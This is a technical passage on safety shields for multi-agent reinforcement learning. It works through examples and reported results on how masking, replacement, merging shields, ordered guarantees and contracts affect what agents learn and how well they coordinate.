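Agents do poorly under P1 mainly because it blocks moves they need, not because they learn poorly under it. When the researchers added P1 to policies trained without a shield, these also did little better than the random baseline. When they added P2 to the same policies, the agents reached their targets about as often as those trained under P2. The study has no centralized shield as a baseline, so it can't show how much overhead remains under P2.

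## How blocked actions change what agents learn

A shield can permit a fast safe policy that the agents never learn. This happened with the Pentagon teams that Melcer and colleagues trained under local shields, and most of those teams' loss is the learning shortfall, *L* − *B*. Blocking an action changes the data an agent learns from, which can help or hurt.

### Which action gets the credit

Q-learning keeps a table with one entry *Q*(*s*, *a*) for each state and action. The entry estimates the return from taking action *a* in state *s* and acting well afterwards. After each step, the agent updates the entry:

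*Q*(*s*, *a*) ← *Q*(*s*, *a*) + α[*r* + γ max *Q*(*s′*, *a′*) − *Q*(*s*, *a*)]

The learning rate α sets how far the entry moves towards the new evidence, and the maximum is over the actions available in the next state. If a shield replaces the agent's action, the designer has to choose whether *a* stands for the proposed action or the executed one.

Suppose a robot stands at a doorway that another robot will occupy for a while. It can go, wait or take a detour. Going is unsafe, so the shield replaces "go" with "wait". Waiting leads to a return of −6 and the detour to −4. All entries start at 0, α is 0.5, and each visit ends with the full return, so the update moves an entry halfway to −6 or −4. The robot always picks the action with the highest entry and breaks ties in the order go, wait, detour. After ten visits, the results are:

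| Method | *Q*(go) | *Q*(wait) | *Q*(detour) | Detours taken | Total return |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replacement, storing the proposed action | −4.50 | −4.50 | −3.94 | 6 | −48 |
| Replacement, storing the executed action | 0 | −5.99 | 0 | 0 | −60 |
| Masking "go" beforehand | Not used | −4.50 | −3.98 | 8 | −44 |

A robot that took the detour every time would earn −40. With masking, the robot loses four points while learning that waiting is worse. Storing the proposed action doubles that loss, because the robot has to learn separately that "go" and "wait" both lead to −6.

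Storing only the executed action fails here. The robot proposes "go", the shield makes it wait, and the bad result lowers the entry for "wait". The entry for "go" stays at 0, so the robot proposes it again. Exploring the detour would not help, since its value of −4 is still below the 0 for "go". The error also spreads to earlier states. If the doorway is one step away and that step has a reward of −1, the robot estimates a return of −1 for this route. It would then reject another route worth −3, although the doorway route earns −7.

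The failure depends on the starting values. If all entries had started at −10, one visit would have raised "wait" above "go", and the robot would have stopped proposing "go". A more reliable solution is to take the maximum only over permitted actions, as *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* does for masking. The agent can also update the values of both the proposed and executed actions, as Alshiekh and colleagues propose, so that the executed action always gets the real reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends that a critic learn from the executed action, not only from the unsafe proposal.

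The best choice also depends on the algorithm. Q-learning is off-policy, meaning it can learn from actions its current policy did not choose. On-policy algorithms such as PPO (proximal policy optimization) adjust a policy using actions drawn from that policy, which excludes a shield's substitute. *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* therefore predicts that the proposed action will suit on-policy learning and the executed action will suit off-policy learning.

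### When the value of "go" depends on a teammate

With several agents, the result of a proposal can change even though the shield stays the same. Suppose two robots reach a crossing. If only one proposes "go", the shield lets it through, and if both do, it holds robot 1. Crossing immediately is worth 10 to robot 1, being held is worth 4, and a detour is worth 7. If robot 2 proposes "go" with probability *p* and robot 1 stores its proposals, the value of "go" to robot 1 is

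10(1 − *p*) + 4*p* = 10 − 6*p*.

| Chance that the shield blocks robot 1 | Value of "go" | Value of the detour | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 8.8 | 7 | Go |
| 0.8 | 5.2 | 7 | Detour |

Robot 2 may hesitate early in training and then learn that the shield favours it, which moves *p* from 0.2 to 0.8. With a learning rate of 0.1, robot 1's estimate falls on average from 8.8 to 5.2 + 3.6 × 0.9ᵏ after *k* more attempts. This average drops below 7 at the seventh attempt.

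Recovery can take much longer. If robot 2 later becomes hesitant again, "go" is again worth 8.8, but robot 1 now takes the detour, which gives it no evidence about the crossing. If robot 1 chooses at random between the two options on 5% of its visits, it tries "go" only once in 40 visits on average, and if it has stopped exploring, it never learns that the value of "go" has changed.

This problem also exists without a shield, and the shield can make it milder. Without one, the robots would collide whenever both went. If a collision were worth −30, the value of "go" would be 10 − 40*p*, which falls by 24, from 2 to −22, over the same range of *p*. With the shield, it falls by only 3.6.

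The example also shows why the convergence proof by Alshiekh and colleagues does not cover independent learners. The proof requires a fixed rule for substituting actions. A fixed centralized shield follows such a rule for joint proposals, since it always corrects the same pair in the same way. For robot 1 alone, however, "go" becomes "wait" with probability *p*, which changes as robot 2 learns.

Storing executed actions makes the value estimate more stable but doesn't improve the decision. Robot 1 would value "go" at 10 because it would record only the successful crossings. It would then keep proposing "go" when *p* is 0.8 and earn 5.2 instead of 7. A local shield avoids the shift in permissions, but robot 1 may then have to wait even when robot 2 isn't going to cross.

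### Penalties for safe moves

Penalizing corrected actions can't change which safe policy is best if the shield is exact, but under a conservative shield, agents are also penalized for safe moves. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues penalize an agent even when a neighbouring shield blocks it at a border. An agent following its leader across a border can therefore receive as large a penalty as one that tries to drive into a parked robot.

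Suppose a six-step route crosses such a border and a nine-step route goes around it. The shield refuses half of all attempts to cross, although the moves would have been safe. The agent can't predict the refusals, because they depend on what other agents request at the same moment. On average it meets ½ + ¼ + ⅛ + … = 1 refusal per trip, so the short route takes seven steps. If each step costs 1 and each refusal carries a penalty *c*, the routes compare as follows:

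| Penalty *c* | Cost of the short route | Cost of the long route | Route the agent learns |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 7 | 9 | Short |
| 1 | 8 | 9 | Short |
| 5 | 12 | 9 | Long |

Any penalty above 2 makes the agent avoid the border and lose two steps on every trip. An observer would see few corrections and might conclude that the shield hardly interferes. ElSayed-Aly and colleagues varied the penalty for collisions but not the penalty for corrections, so their experiments don't show how often agents learn such detours.

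Penalties also give an agent useful information when the blocked actions really are dangerous. *Online Shielding for Reinforcement Learning* (2022) tested an "informed" shield, which gave an agent a reward of −100 for every action the shield blocked, including actions the agent had not tried. The agent learned better than with an ordinary shield, although neither shield let it explore the blocked actions.

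The same study removed the shield every 10,000 training steps and ran the current policy for 1,000 games. In these tests, agents trained without a shield performed much better and broke the safety rule less often than agents trained with one. Agents that had received no feedback about blocked actions had not learned the rule at all. This matters little if the shield stays on after training, but it is a serious drawback if the designer plans to remove it.

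### Joint actions that agents never try

Exploration is harder when two agents must change their behaviour together to make a good move. In the corridor example, blue stands in cell 3 and orange in cell 4. Both can safely move left at once, but orange can't move left while blue stays. Suppose blue has learned to stay and has no reason of its own to move. If it picks one of its three actions at random on 5% of steps, it moves left on one step in 60.

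Orange's proposal to move left therefore succeeds once in 60 attempts. Suppose that success is worth 10 to orange, a correction costs it 1, and staying is worth 0. The average value of "left" is

(1 × 10 − 59 × 1)/60 ≈ −0.82.

Orange learns to stay, and the agents almost never try the joint move that would help them. Without the penalty, the average would be about +0.17, and orange would keep trying. Without the shield, and with the collision penalty of 30 from the grid experiments, the average would be about −29. Failed attempts under a shield are penalized much less than collisions without one, but even a small penalty can keep agents from discovering a good joint action that the shield permits.

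If the shield always blocks a joint action, the action never reaches the environment and the agents get no data about it. This does no harm when the action is unsafe, but if it is safe, more training can't correct the mistake. Local shields leave many safe joint actions untried. At the crossing shared by ten agents, a fixed product set excludes at least nine of the eleven safe joint actions. A centralized critic can still output values for them, but only by extrapolating from other joint actions.

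*Learning a Shield from Catastrophic Action Effects* (2022) explains that masking actions during training makes data collection more efficient, because the agent avoids actions already known to be unsafe, but that an error in the shield can exclude the best safe action. A designer can revise the shield as data arrive, but the agent must then sometimes try actions that the current shield blocks. *Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) finds that this creates a trade-off between safety and exploration.

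### Masking, replacement and projection compared

In continuous control, designers can also use projection, a form of replacement that picks the safe action nearest to the proposed one. Masking in this setting restricts the range from which the agent chooses. Agents explore differently under these methods even when the methods enforce the same limit.

Suppose an agent picks steering angles evenly between −30° and 30°, but only angles between −20° and 20° are safe, so a third of its proposals are unsafe. Projection changes these to −20° or 20°, so the agent tries the two limits far more often than any other angle. Random replacement spreads them evenly over the safe range. The continuous masking method in *Provably Safe Reinforcement Learning* instead shrinks the range by a third, so a proposal of 30° becomes 20° and a proposal of 15° becomes 10°.

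The paper compares the three methods with a single agent on two simulated tasks, balancing a pendulum and stabilizing a quadrotor that flies in a vertical plane. The researchers used five learning algorithms, with ten training runs for each, and gave every method the same set of safe states. All three methods prevented violations, while the unprotected learners still had some after converging.

On the quadrotor task, the harder of the two, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking. The researchers also compared four ways of recording a corrected action:

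| What the agent stores | Result on the quadrotor task |
|---|---|
| Proposed action with the real reward | Much worse with projection than with replacement |
| Proposed action with a penalty | Highest reward with both replacement and projection |
| Executed action with the real reward | Seemed to help projection but hurt replacement |
| Both the penalized proposal and the executed action | Seemed to help projection but hurt replacement |

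With the penalty, agents even outperformed the average unprotected learner. The shield's information about which actions were unsafe probably helped, as it did for the informed shield.

The result does not show that replacement is the best method in general. The masking method requires the safe actions to form a box with the same centre as the full range of actions. If they don't, it has to exclude some safe actions, which puts it at a disadvantage. Earlier single-task comparisons that the paper reviews also had mixed results. In one driving study, masking converged slightly faster than projection. In another, masked agents reached their goals less often, but they had only three actions to choose from.

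More recent results add evidence for masking. Pranger and Könighofer trained a single agent with masked PPO and with ordinary PPO in two grid worlds, averaging five runs. In the world with slippery ground and lava, the masked agent earned high rewards early, with few violations. The unmasked agent reached a reasonable reward but kept falling into the lava throughout training. In the other world, the agent had to reach a goal while avoiding an adversary that patrolled a fixed route. The masked agent quickly learned to reach the goal, while the unmasked agent never learned to avoid capture reliably. Pranger and Könighofer warn that replacement may bias the learning signal, but they did not test it against masking.

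These benchmarks can't show which method is best for teams, because each had only one learner. Random replacement encourages exploration in a single agent, but in a team it also makes that agent's movements harder for its teammates to predict. Masking each agent separately requires the allowed joint actions to form a product set, which may exclude the best joint action. Projecting a joint action can change the action of an agent whose proposal would have been safe with a different teammate. The penalty for the correction may then go to an agent that could not have detected the conflict.

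### Fewer mistakes and ready-made conventions

Restricting actions can also make learning easier. A learner without a shield crashes during training, and each crash may end an episode before it can learn something else. Alshiekh and colleagues trained a simulated car to drive around a block and restarted it after every crash. The shielded car learned faster and never crashed, while the unshielded car was still crashing at the end. In their water tank task, two learning algorithms found the best policy with and without a shield, but the shielded versions found it much sooner. In the submarine game *Seaquest*, the shield prevented violations without changing performance.

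In teams, restriction has a further advantage, because it can settle which of several equally good conventions the agents follow. Suppose two robots meet head-on in a wide corridor. Each can pass on its own left or its own right. They get past each other if both choose left or both choose right:

| | Robot 2 passes left | Robot 2 passes right |
|---|---|---|
| **Robot 1 passes left** | Success | They block each other |
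| **Robot 1 passes right** | They block each other | Success |

Suppose two robots can pass each other only if both choose left or both choose right. If they choose at random, they fail half the time. They can learn to coordinate, but because each is adjusting to the other, both may switch sides at once and block each other again. If a shield removes "left" for both, only (right, right) remains and the failures end immediately. The shield also blocks (left, left), which would have succeeded, but the team loses nothing because (right, right) is just as good.

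Shoham and Tennenholtz studied such restrictions in *On Social Laws for Artificial Agent Societies* (1995). A social law forbids certain actions in certain situations before the agents start to act, much as traffic law requires drivers to keep to one side of the road. They call a law useful if every agent can still reach its goals as long as the others obey the law. A law that makes every agent stand still prevents collisions but is not useful, because it also keeps the agents from reaching their goals. With a social law, the designer does the coordination work instead of the agents. Shoham and Tennenholtz prove that finding a useful law is NP-complete in general, so no known method solves every large case efficiently.

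A local shield can work as a social law when it gives one agent the right of way, but the law is useful only if the other agent eventually gets a turn.

### Probabilistic logic shields as a way to choose an equilibrium

*Analyzing Probabilistic Logic Shields for Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Chatterji and Acar, 2024) tested whether restrictions can steer learners towards cooperation in games with several Nash equilibria. In a Nash equilibrium, no agent can do better by changing only its own strategy, so a team can get stuck in a poor equilibrium.

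A probabilistic logic shield does not have to block an action completely. It can lower the action's probability according to how likely the action is to break a rule:

π⁺(*a* | *s*) = π(*a* | *s*) × *P*(safe | *s*, *a*) / *P*(safe | *s*)

π is the agent's own policy, and π⁺ the policy it follows under the shield. Suppose an agent chooses equally between two actions, one that is certainly safe and one that is safe with probability 0.2. The denominator is 0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.6, so the shield raises the safe action's probability to 0.5/0.6 ≈ 0.83 and lowers the other's to 0.17. This kind of shield makes violations less likely but does not guarantee safety at every step. Chatterji and Acar use "safe" for any behaviour the designer wants, including following social norms.

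Chatterji and Acar's simplest game was the stag hunt. Two agents earn 5 each if both hunt the stag, but an agent that hunts it alone is penalized. Hunting a hare needs no partner, and if both agents hunt hares, they earn 2 each. The agents learned independently with PPO. All the paper's results are averages over five training runs.

| Shield | Test reward | Share of cooperation |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.99 ± 0.02 | 0.01 |
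| Forbids hunting the hare | 5.00 ± 0.00 | 1.00 |
| Steers towards 60% stag and 40% hare | 2.63 ± 0.43 | 0.58 |

Unshielded agents settled on hunting the hare. Forbidding this more than doubled their reward and produced a perfect score, because it left them only the cooperative action. The experiment shows that a designer who knows the better equilibrium can impose it, but not that the agents learned to find it. The 60–40 mixture is also a Nash equilibrium, but it yielded only about half as much reward as full cooperation.

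The centipede game tests cooperation over many rounds. A pot grows each round until one agent stops and takes the larger share, or until 50 rounds have passed. Standard game theory predicts that the first player stops at once. Agents with a shield against early stopping earned 100.50 in every test, whether they used PPO or Q-learning. Unshielded agents averaged between 30 and 43, and their results varied greatly between runs.

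Exploration explains part of this gap. If two Q-learning agents each continue with probability ½, both continue in only a quarter of rounds. They reach the fifth stage with probability 0.25⁴, or once in 256 games, so they see little evidence that continuing leads to higher rewards. Removing the option to stop early gives them that evidence from the start.

In a grid version of the stag hunt, agents had to move to the stag to hunt it, or they could harvest plants instead. The weak shield required cooperation only when both agents were near a stag, while the strong shield promoted it more generally. The table gives averages per episode for two agents trained with PPO.

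| Shield | Plants | Stags | Penalties for hunting alone | Test reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.74 | 0.09 | 5.50 | 16.07 ± 5.80 |
| Weak | 18.73 | 12.80 | 14.25 | 79.80 ± 38.33 |
| Strong | 11.33 | 77.32 | 11.07 | 393.07 ± 65.27 |

This is better evidence that restriction helps learning, because the agents still had to learn how to move and hunt together. Agents with the stronger shield earned almost five times as much reward as agents with the weaker one, but the stronger shield also contained more of the designer's knowledge about how to play well.

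Chatterji and Acar then shielded only some agents in groups of five. In the grid stag hunt, the number of stags rose with the number of shielded agents. The effect was strongest when all agents shared policy and critic networks. With only two shielded agents, these groups already cooperated far more than groups that shared only a critic or nothing. Training a shielded agent changes the shared network, so the unshielded agents change their behaviour too. Without any shields, however, the groups with fully shared networks did worst.

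The same influence can do harm, as in a public goods game with five agents. Each agent could keep its coins or put them into a common pot, which was multiplied by a random factor and divided equally. The shielded agents always contributed. When the average factor was between 1 and 5, shielding more agents raised the group's reward. When it was 0.5, the group got back only half a coin on average for each coin contributed, so shielding more agents lowered the reward. With fully shared networks, the unshielded agents also contributed more, even at a loss to themselves.

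### When a restriction pays for itself

A restriction can speed up early learning but reduce the final reward. Suppose that in the corridor, passing on the left earns 10, passing on the right earns 8, and blocking each other earns 0. Unrestricted robots choose at random for their first 200 meetings, earning an average of (10 + 8 + 0 + 0)/4 = 4.5 per meeting, and then settle on the left for 10. Robots that may only pass on the right earn 8 from the beginning.

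The restriction gains 3.5 points in each of the first 200 meetings, or 700 in total, and loses 2 in each later meeting, so 350 later meetings cancel the gain. It therefore raises the total score only if the robots meet fewer than 550 times. If the unrestricted robots needed 2,000 meetings to settle, that limit would be 5,500.

A restriction can keep its advantage if the unrestricted robots never find the better convention. In the stag hunt, unshielded agents stayed at a reward of about 2, so any restriction that secured more would have remained better however long they played. If passing on either side earns the same reward, restricting robots to one side doesn't lower what they earn later. Adalat and colleagues also found cases in which stricter contracts, which limit what each agent may do, helped agents learn.

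Blocking actions is most likely to speed up learning when those actions are harmful or only offer another way to do what the agents can already do. It tends to slow learning when corrections depend on choices the agent can't observe, when penalties apply to safe moves, or when the agents can discover a good joint action only through attempts that the shield keeps blocking. An exact shield can rule out penalties for safe moves, but the other two problems can occur even when the shield permits the best safe policy.

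## Shared information and commitments as remedies

Factored and local shields block safe joint actions because each has to allow for whatever the agents outside its control might do. Designers can narrow these possibilities by letting the shields share information while the agents move, as merging shields do, or by binding the agents to commitments in advance, through ordered guarantees or contracts.

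### Merging the shields of nearby agents

In the method of Xiao and colleagues, each agent starts with its own shield, which covers the states that the agent can reach within the next *k* steps. At every time step, the algorithm goes through three phases:

1. **Clustering.** The algorithm sorts the agents into groups, for example by putting agents that are close together in one group.
2. **Reconstruction.** A group whose members haven't changed keeps its shield until the shield's *k* steps run out. For every other group, the algorithm computes a new shield from the states of all the members. Shields therefore merge when agents come together and split when they move apart.
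3. **Shielding.** Each shield checks its group's joint action and replaces it if it is unsafe. Agents whose actions change receive a penalty.

No border runs through a merged shield, so a convoy that factored shields would break up can advance as one line.

The computation uses the same kind of safety game as other shields, but adds a clock that ends the game after *k* steps. The game includes only the states the group can reach in that time, so the method works even in unbounded spaces. A robot on an open grid can reach 13 cells within two steps, counting the one it stands on. A two-step shield therefore covers 13² = 169 placements for two robots and 13⁴ = 28,561 for four. Four robots on a whole nine-by-nine map have 43 million possible placements.

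This approach saves less computation as groups grow. Xiao and colleagues acknowledge that if all agents gather in one place, the algorithm has to compute a single centralized shield. Ten robots in a queue could form one group with up to 13¹⁰ (about 138 billion) possible placements within two steps. Factored shields cause the longest delays in queues, so the groups that would benefit most from merging also require the most computation.

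A merged shield can also cause some unnecessary waiting. It may replace an unsafe joint action with any safe one, so a conflict between two robots in a group of four could stop the other two as well. The centralized shield of ElSayed-Aly and colleagues instead changes as few agents' actions as possible.

### Safety that lasts only *k* steps

The short horizon weakens the safety guarantee. Suppose a robot moves three cells per step and can slow down by one cell per step, and another robot is parked six cells ahead. If the moving robot brakes now, it moves two cells, then one, and stops in time. If it keeps its speed for one step and then brakes, it moves three cells, then two, then one, and hits the parked robot. A shield with *k* = 2 checks only the first two of these three steps, finds no collision and lets the robot keep its speed.

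A new shield with *k* = 3 would block the move. But the algorithm keeps a shield until its *k* steps run out, so in its last step the shield checks only one step ahead. Xiao and colleagues prove that each shield keeps its group safe for as long as it lasts, but not that the next shield will always start from a state with a safe way out. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* likewise notes that a *k*-step lookahead does not guarantee lasting safety. A designer can avoid the problem by recomputing shields at every step and choosing a *k* that covers the longest braking manoeuvre. On a grid where agents can always stop at once, *k* = 1 is enough to prevent collisions.

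The same paper describes a related method by Raju and colleagues, in which nearby agents exchange their planned moves for the next *k* steps and resolve conflicts in an agreed order of priority. This method needs immediate communication and an environment without random effects.

### Merging shields on grids and in open space

Xiao and colleagues compared merging shields with factored ones on four grid maps. Four agents used CQ-learning to learn to reach randomly assigned targets. They lost 1 point per step and 10 per collision, and gained 100 for reaching the target. Neither kind of shield allowed any collisions. The agents with merging shields needed fewer steps than those with factored shields, and eventually did about as well as agents without a shield.

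The size of the improvement is hard to judge because both the main paper and the short companion paper show the step counts only as curves, and the curves in the main paper plot the minimum rather than the average.

In the main paper, Xiao and colleagues also state that centralized shielding fails in practice with two agents. This misreports the 2021 experiments, in which ElSayed-Aly and colleagues computed centralized shields for two agents on all four maps and failed only with more than two. Xiao and colleagues could therefore have added a two-agent test with a centralized baseline, which would have shown how much overhead remains after merging.

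Xiao and colleagues' other experiments used particles with momentum in an open space, where an agent that chooses "stay" keeps its velocity and one that chooses "brake" needs more distance to stop at higher speeds. In the "spread" task, agents had to reach their targets without colliding. In the "adversary" task, a quarter of the agents were opponents that the others had to mislead about the target. The experiments compared shield merging to control barrier functions, which limit how fast an agent may approach the edge of the safe region, and to simple penalties for collisions. The table shows mean rewards for agents trained with MADDPG.

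| Task | Agents | Merging shields | Barrier functions | Penalties only | Collisions with penalties only |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spread | 4 | −77 ± 8 | −75 ± 6 | −84 ± 6 | 1.3 |
| Spread | 8 | −112 ± 10 | −118 ± 12 | −119 ± 9 | 10.0 |
| Spread | 12 | −129 ± 9 | −138 ± 11 | −141 ± 9 | 38.2 |
| Adversary | 4 | −25 ± 3 | −23 ± 3 | −30 ± 4 | 1.1 |
| Adversary | 8 | −1 ± 3 | −2 ± 5 | −5 ± 8 | 6.8 |
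| Adversary | 12 | 21 ± 9 | 18 ± 8 | 16 ± 8 | 43.5 |

Agents with merging shields or barrier functions never collided. In teams of four, agents with barrier functions scored two points more on both tasks. In teams of twelve, agents with merging shields scored nine points more on spread and three more on adversary. Xiao and colleagues conclude that their shields remain less conservative as the team grows. The evidence for this is weak, because the ± ranges overlap in every row of the results table. Xiao and colleagues call the ± values variances. If they are standard deviations over the ten test runs, the nine-point difference is about two standard errors, and the other differences are smaller relative to their errors.

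In the last tests, the shields were given no model and the agents could not brake. The agents first collected 300,000 roll-outs, from which a neural network learned to predict their next positions. When the team grew from four agents to eight, the safety rate under merging shields fell by no more than 5% and stayed above 90%. With penalties only, it fell by 10% on spread and 20% on adversary. The rate appears to be the share of steps without a collision, although the printed formula counts steps with a collision. A rate of 90% would then mean a collision in one step out of ten, far from a guarantee of safety. Xiao and colleagues name accumulating model errors as a limitation.

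### Guarantees in a fixed order

Agents can operate without communicating if each agent's shield relies on guarantees that other agents' shields enforce. *Compositional Shielding and Reinforcement Learning for Multi-Agent Systems* illustrates this with a platoon of cars. The environment drives the front car, and each of the other cars has its own agent. Each second, an agent chooses whether to brake at 2 m/s², hold its speed or accelerate at 2 m/s². It observes its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Every gap must stay between 0 and 200 m, and cars that collide come to a standstill.

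Under this rule, car 2 can't have a local shield. Car 1 might hit it from behind, and a damaged car 2 could no longer control its distance to car 3. Observing the gap behind it would not help, because car 2 doesn't control car 1.

The solution is to compute car 2's shield assuming that car 1 never hits car 2. Car 1's shield enforces this by keeping a safe distance between them. Car 3's shield can then rely on the guarantees of cars 1 and 2, and so on up the platoon. In general, the computation for agent *i* removes all behaviour that would break the guarantees of agents 1 to *i* − 1 and builds a local shield from what is left. If this works for every agent, the shields together enforce all the guarantees.

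The fixed order prevents circular reasoning. If two robots could each enter a crossing assuming the other would avoid a collision, both might enter. With a fixed order, agent 1 can't rely on the other agents, so its guarantee holds whatever they do.

Some overhead remains, because each car still has to allow for anything the car ahead might do. Suppose two controlled cars are travelling at 20 m/s, and the leader starts to brake a second before the follower. Both brake until they reach the lowest speed in the model, which is 10 m/s in reverse. The gap shrinks by 1 m in the first second, by 2 m in each of the next 14 and by 1 m in the last, a total of 30 m. The local shield therefore can't let the follower hold its speed at a gap of 30 m or less. A centralized shield could permit a much smaller gap by making both cars brake at the same time. The team's cost in this task is the sum of the gaps,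 so the extra distance is coordination overhead. Only the gap behind the car at the very front has to allow for sudden braking under any shield, because no agent controls that car.

Local shields are much faster to compute than a centralized one. The researchers stopped computing a centralized shield for three cars after 12 hours, with less than 3% of the work done. When they lowered the maximum gap from 200 m to 50 m, the centralized shield took 78 minutes and the corresponding local shields took 3 seconds. With the 200 m gap, a single local shield took 6.5 seconds, and all nine agents in a ten-car platoon could use it.

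### Training one agent at a time

The shields also make it possible to train the agents one after another. Car 1 can no longer affect car 2, because its shield prevents it from crashing into car 2. Car 3 still affects car 2, which has to follow it. Training therefore starts with the agent directly behind the front car and moves toward the rear, in the opposite order to the guarantees. By the time an agent trains, the policies of all the agents that can affect it are final, so it faces the same distribution of situations during and after training.

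This procedure works only if influence between any two agents never runs both ways, whether directly or through a chain of others. It also doesn't guarantee the best result for the team, since each agent minimizes only its own cost. If learning finds a unique best policy for each agent, the result is Pareto optimal, meaning no agent's cost can fall without another's rising. For example, a car near the front might lower its own cost by 5 points through jerky driving that raises the total cost of the cars behind it by 20. Smoother driving would lower the team's cost by 15 points, but the jerky policy can still be Pareto optimal because changing it would raise that car's cost.

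The researchers trained a ten-car platoon ten times and tested each run on 1,000 episodes. They compared their method with MAPPO, a multi-agent version of PPO, which ran without a shield and received a penalty of 1,600 for every unsafe step. The average gap in the table is the cost divided by the nine gaps and by 100 seconds.

| Method | Cost | Average gap | Safe in every test episode |
|---|---|---|---|
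| Random actions under local shields | 71,871 | 80 m | Yes |
| One agent at a time, under local shields | 26,435 at best | 29 m | Yes |
| MAPPO without a shield | 16,854 at best | At most 19 m | No |

The best MAPPO policy kept the cars closer together but risked a crash. Many other MAPPO runs ended with costs above 100,000, mostly because of penalties. The ten-metre difference between the best policies therefore includes the extra distance kept for safety as well as the coordination overhead, and the two can't be separated without a centralized shield as a baseline. The researchers also trained a single policy to choose all nine actions at once under the local shields. In theory, this policy could have coordinated the cars better, but it did little better than random actions, probably because it had too many joint actions to learn about.

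Their other case study was a network of ten chemical production units that pass material to one another and finally to two consumers. Each unit can open or close its inflows but can't stop its outflows, and it observes only a timer and its own tank. No tank may hold 50 litres or more, and units 9 and 10, which supply the consumers, must not run dry. Unit 9 can't avoid running dry on its own, because its outside supplier may deliver less than the consumer takes. The designers therefore had every unit guarantee that it would not run dry. Computing the shields took less than a second. Training one agent at a time gave a cost of 172, compared with 292 for a single policy in charge of all units and 291 for the best MAPPO result.

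The added guarantees can themselves cause overhead. The safety rule allows units 1 to 8 to run dry, but the shields don't. A unit may therefore have to buy material at a high price to protect a downstream unit that already has enough. The experiments don't measure this extra expense. The researchers call finding good guarantees "an art" and leave automatic methods to future work.

### Contracts between agents that rely on each other

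A fixed order doesn't suit every team. Suppose robot 1 has to give way at an east door and robot 2 at a west door. Each relies on the other to let it pass, so neither can come first in the order. Adalat and colleagues handle such cases with a contract, which is a list of obligations (φ₁, …, φₙ), one for each agent, that together imply the team's safety rule. Each obligation is itself a safety rule, such as "always give way at the east door". An agent's shield may rely on all the other agents' obligations, because the method checks the whole contract at once.

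To check a contract, the algorithm builds a small automaton for each obligation that records whether the agent has broken it. It combines these automata with the model of the environment, then prunes the combined states as it would for an ordinary shield, with two differences. It first removes every state in which an agent has broken its obligation, and it then keeps a state only if some product set of actions is certain to keep the team within the remaining states.

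The states that remain form the greatest fixed point, which is the largest set in which the team can always stay. The algorithm certifies the contract if the starting state is among them and the obligations together imply the safety rule. It then chooses one product set in each state and gives each agent its part as a list of permitted actions. Any combination of these actions keeps the team within the remaining states, so the agents fulfil all their obligations without exchanging messages.

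Requiring a product set removes no more states than ordinary pruning under the same obligations, because a single safe joint action is itself a product set. The loss comes later, when the algorithm picks the product set whose lists are longest in total and breaks ties by the number of joint actions. Rewards play no part in the choice. Obligations affect it by ruling out some of the options. For example, if agent 2 is obliged to wait at a two-agent crossing, agent 1's list can include "enter".

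Under a contract, each agent must also work out its own list from the current contract and its observations so far. If an agent can't tell apart two states with different lists, it needs more information to apply the contract.

### A runner, two doors and two holders

The Pressure Plate benchmark shows what a commitment can achieve. A runner has to pass through two doors to reach a goal. Each door stays open only while its assigned teammate, called a holder, stands on a pressure plate. The safety rule requires that, until the team reaches the goal, a runner inside or beyond a door always has a way back.

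Suppose the first holder is on its plate and the door is open. If the runner enters and the holder then walks away, the door will close and trap the runner. A local shield that allows for any behaviour by the holders must therefore keep the runner out of both doors. Adalat and colleagues used such a shield as a baseline, and the runner can never reach the goal under it. A centralized shield could keep the holders in place while the runner passes, so the whole loss is coordination overhead.

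The contract has three obligations:

| Agent | Obligation |
|---|---|
| First holder | Never abandon the first plate before the team reaches the goal |
| Second holder | Never abandon the second plate before the team reaches the goal |
| Runner | Always keep a way back, as the safety rule requires |

Once the first holder steps on its plate, its list no longer includes moves off the plate. The runner's shield can then let the runner enter, because the door will stay open behind it. The same happens at the second door. The holders give up their freedom to move, but they have little use for it because their rewards mainly encourage them to reach their plates.

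### The recovery theorem

Adalat and colleagues collect all their certified contracts in a library. Let π* be a best safe policy that always takes the same joint action in the same state. They prove that if at least one contract in the library permits every action π* takes in every state it reaches, then the best return available under the library equals the best safe return.

The proof is similar to the one for an exact centralized shield, because certified contracts permit only safe behaviour and one of them permits π*. If some contract in the library permits the fastest safe policy, then *B* = *S* as well.

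The designer usually can't check in advance whether the library contains a suitable contract, because the agents are supposed to find π* by learning. A designer who knew π* could write a contract that permits exactly its actions, provided the obligations can refer to those actions. The experiments also limited obligations to simple formulas such as "always *p*" or "next *p*", where *p* is a basic statement about the agents or the environment. If the library doesn't contain a suitable contract, more training can't recover the lost return.

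### Choosing a contract by its results

The agents use one contract at a time, so they need a way to find a good one. Adalat and colleagues treat this as a bandit problem, named after a gambler who has to find the best of several slot machines by playing them. The team trains under one contract for a block of five or ten episodes, and the algorithm records the average return. After trying each contract once, it chooses the one with the highest value of

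recent average return + β √(ln(1 + *N*) / *N*꜀),

where *N*꜀ counts the blocks played under contract *c* and *N* is the total over all contracts. The second term favours contracts that the team has rarely tried. Old blocks gradually lose weight, because a contract that worked badly for untrained agents may work well later.

Suppose β = 1. Contract A has an average return of 6 over eight blocks, and contract B has 5.2 from one block. Their values are 6 + √(ln 10 / 8) ≈ 6.54 and 5.2 + √(ln 10) ≈ 6.72, so the team tries B again. If B earns 5.2 once more, its value falls below A's and the team returns to A.

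The team stays safe because it uses only certified contracts and changes contracts only between episodes. The agents have to communicate at these points to agree on the next contract, and may also have to share their returns. The theory does not guarantee that the bandit will settle on the best contract.

### Contracts on six benchmarks

Adalat and colleagues tested contracts on six cooperative benchmarks with two or three agents, using three runs of one million steps for each setting. The last column of the table counts the contracts in the library whose obligations are stricter than the safety rule.

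| Benchmark | Safety rule | Candidates | Certified | Stricter than the rule |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Cars keep a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 | 1 |
| Connector | Agents keep reserved routes clear | 4,097 | 81 | 1 |
| Flatland | Trains never deadlock | 4,097 | 337 | 2 |
| Level-Based Foraging | Attempts to load food never fail | 4,097 | 390 | 1 |
| Pressure Plate | The runner always has a way back | 2 | 1 | 1 |
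| RWARE | Empty robots don't block robots with requested shelves | 1,369 | 16 | 0 |

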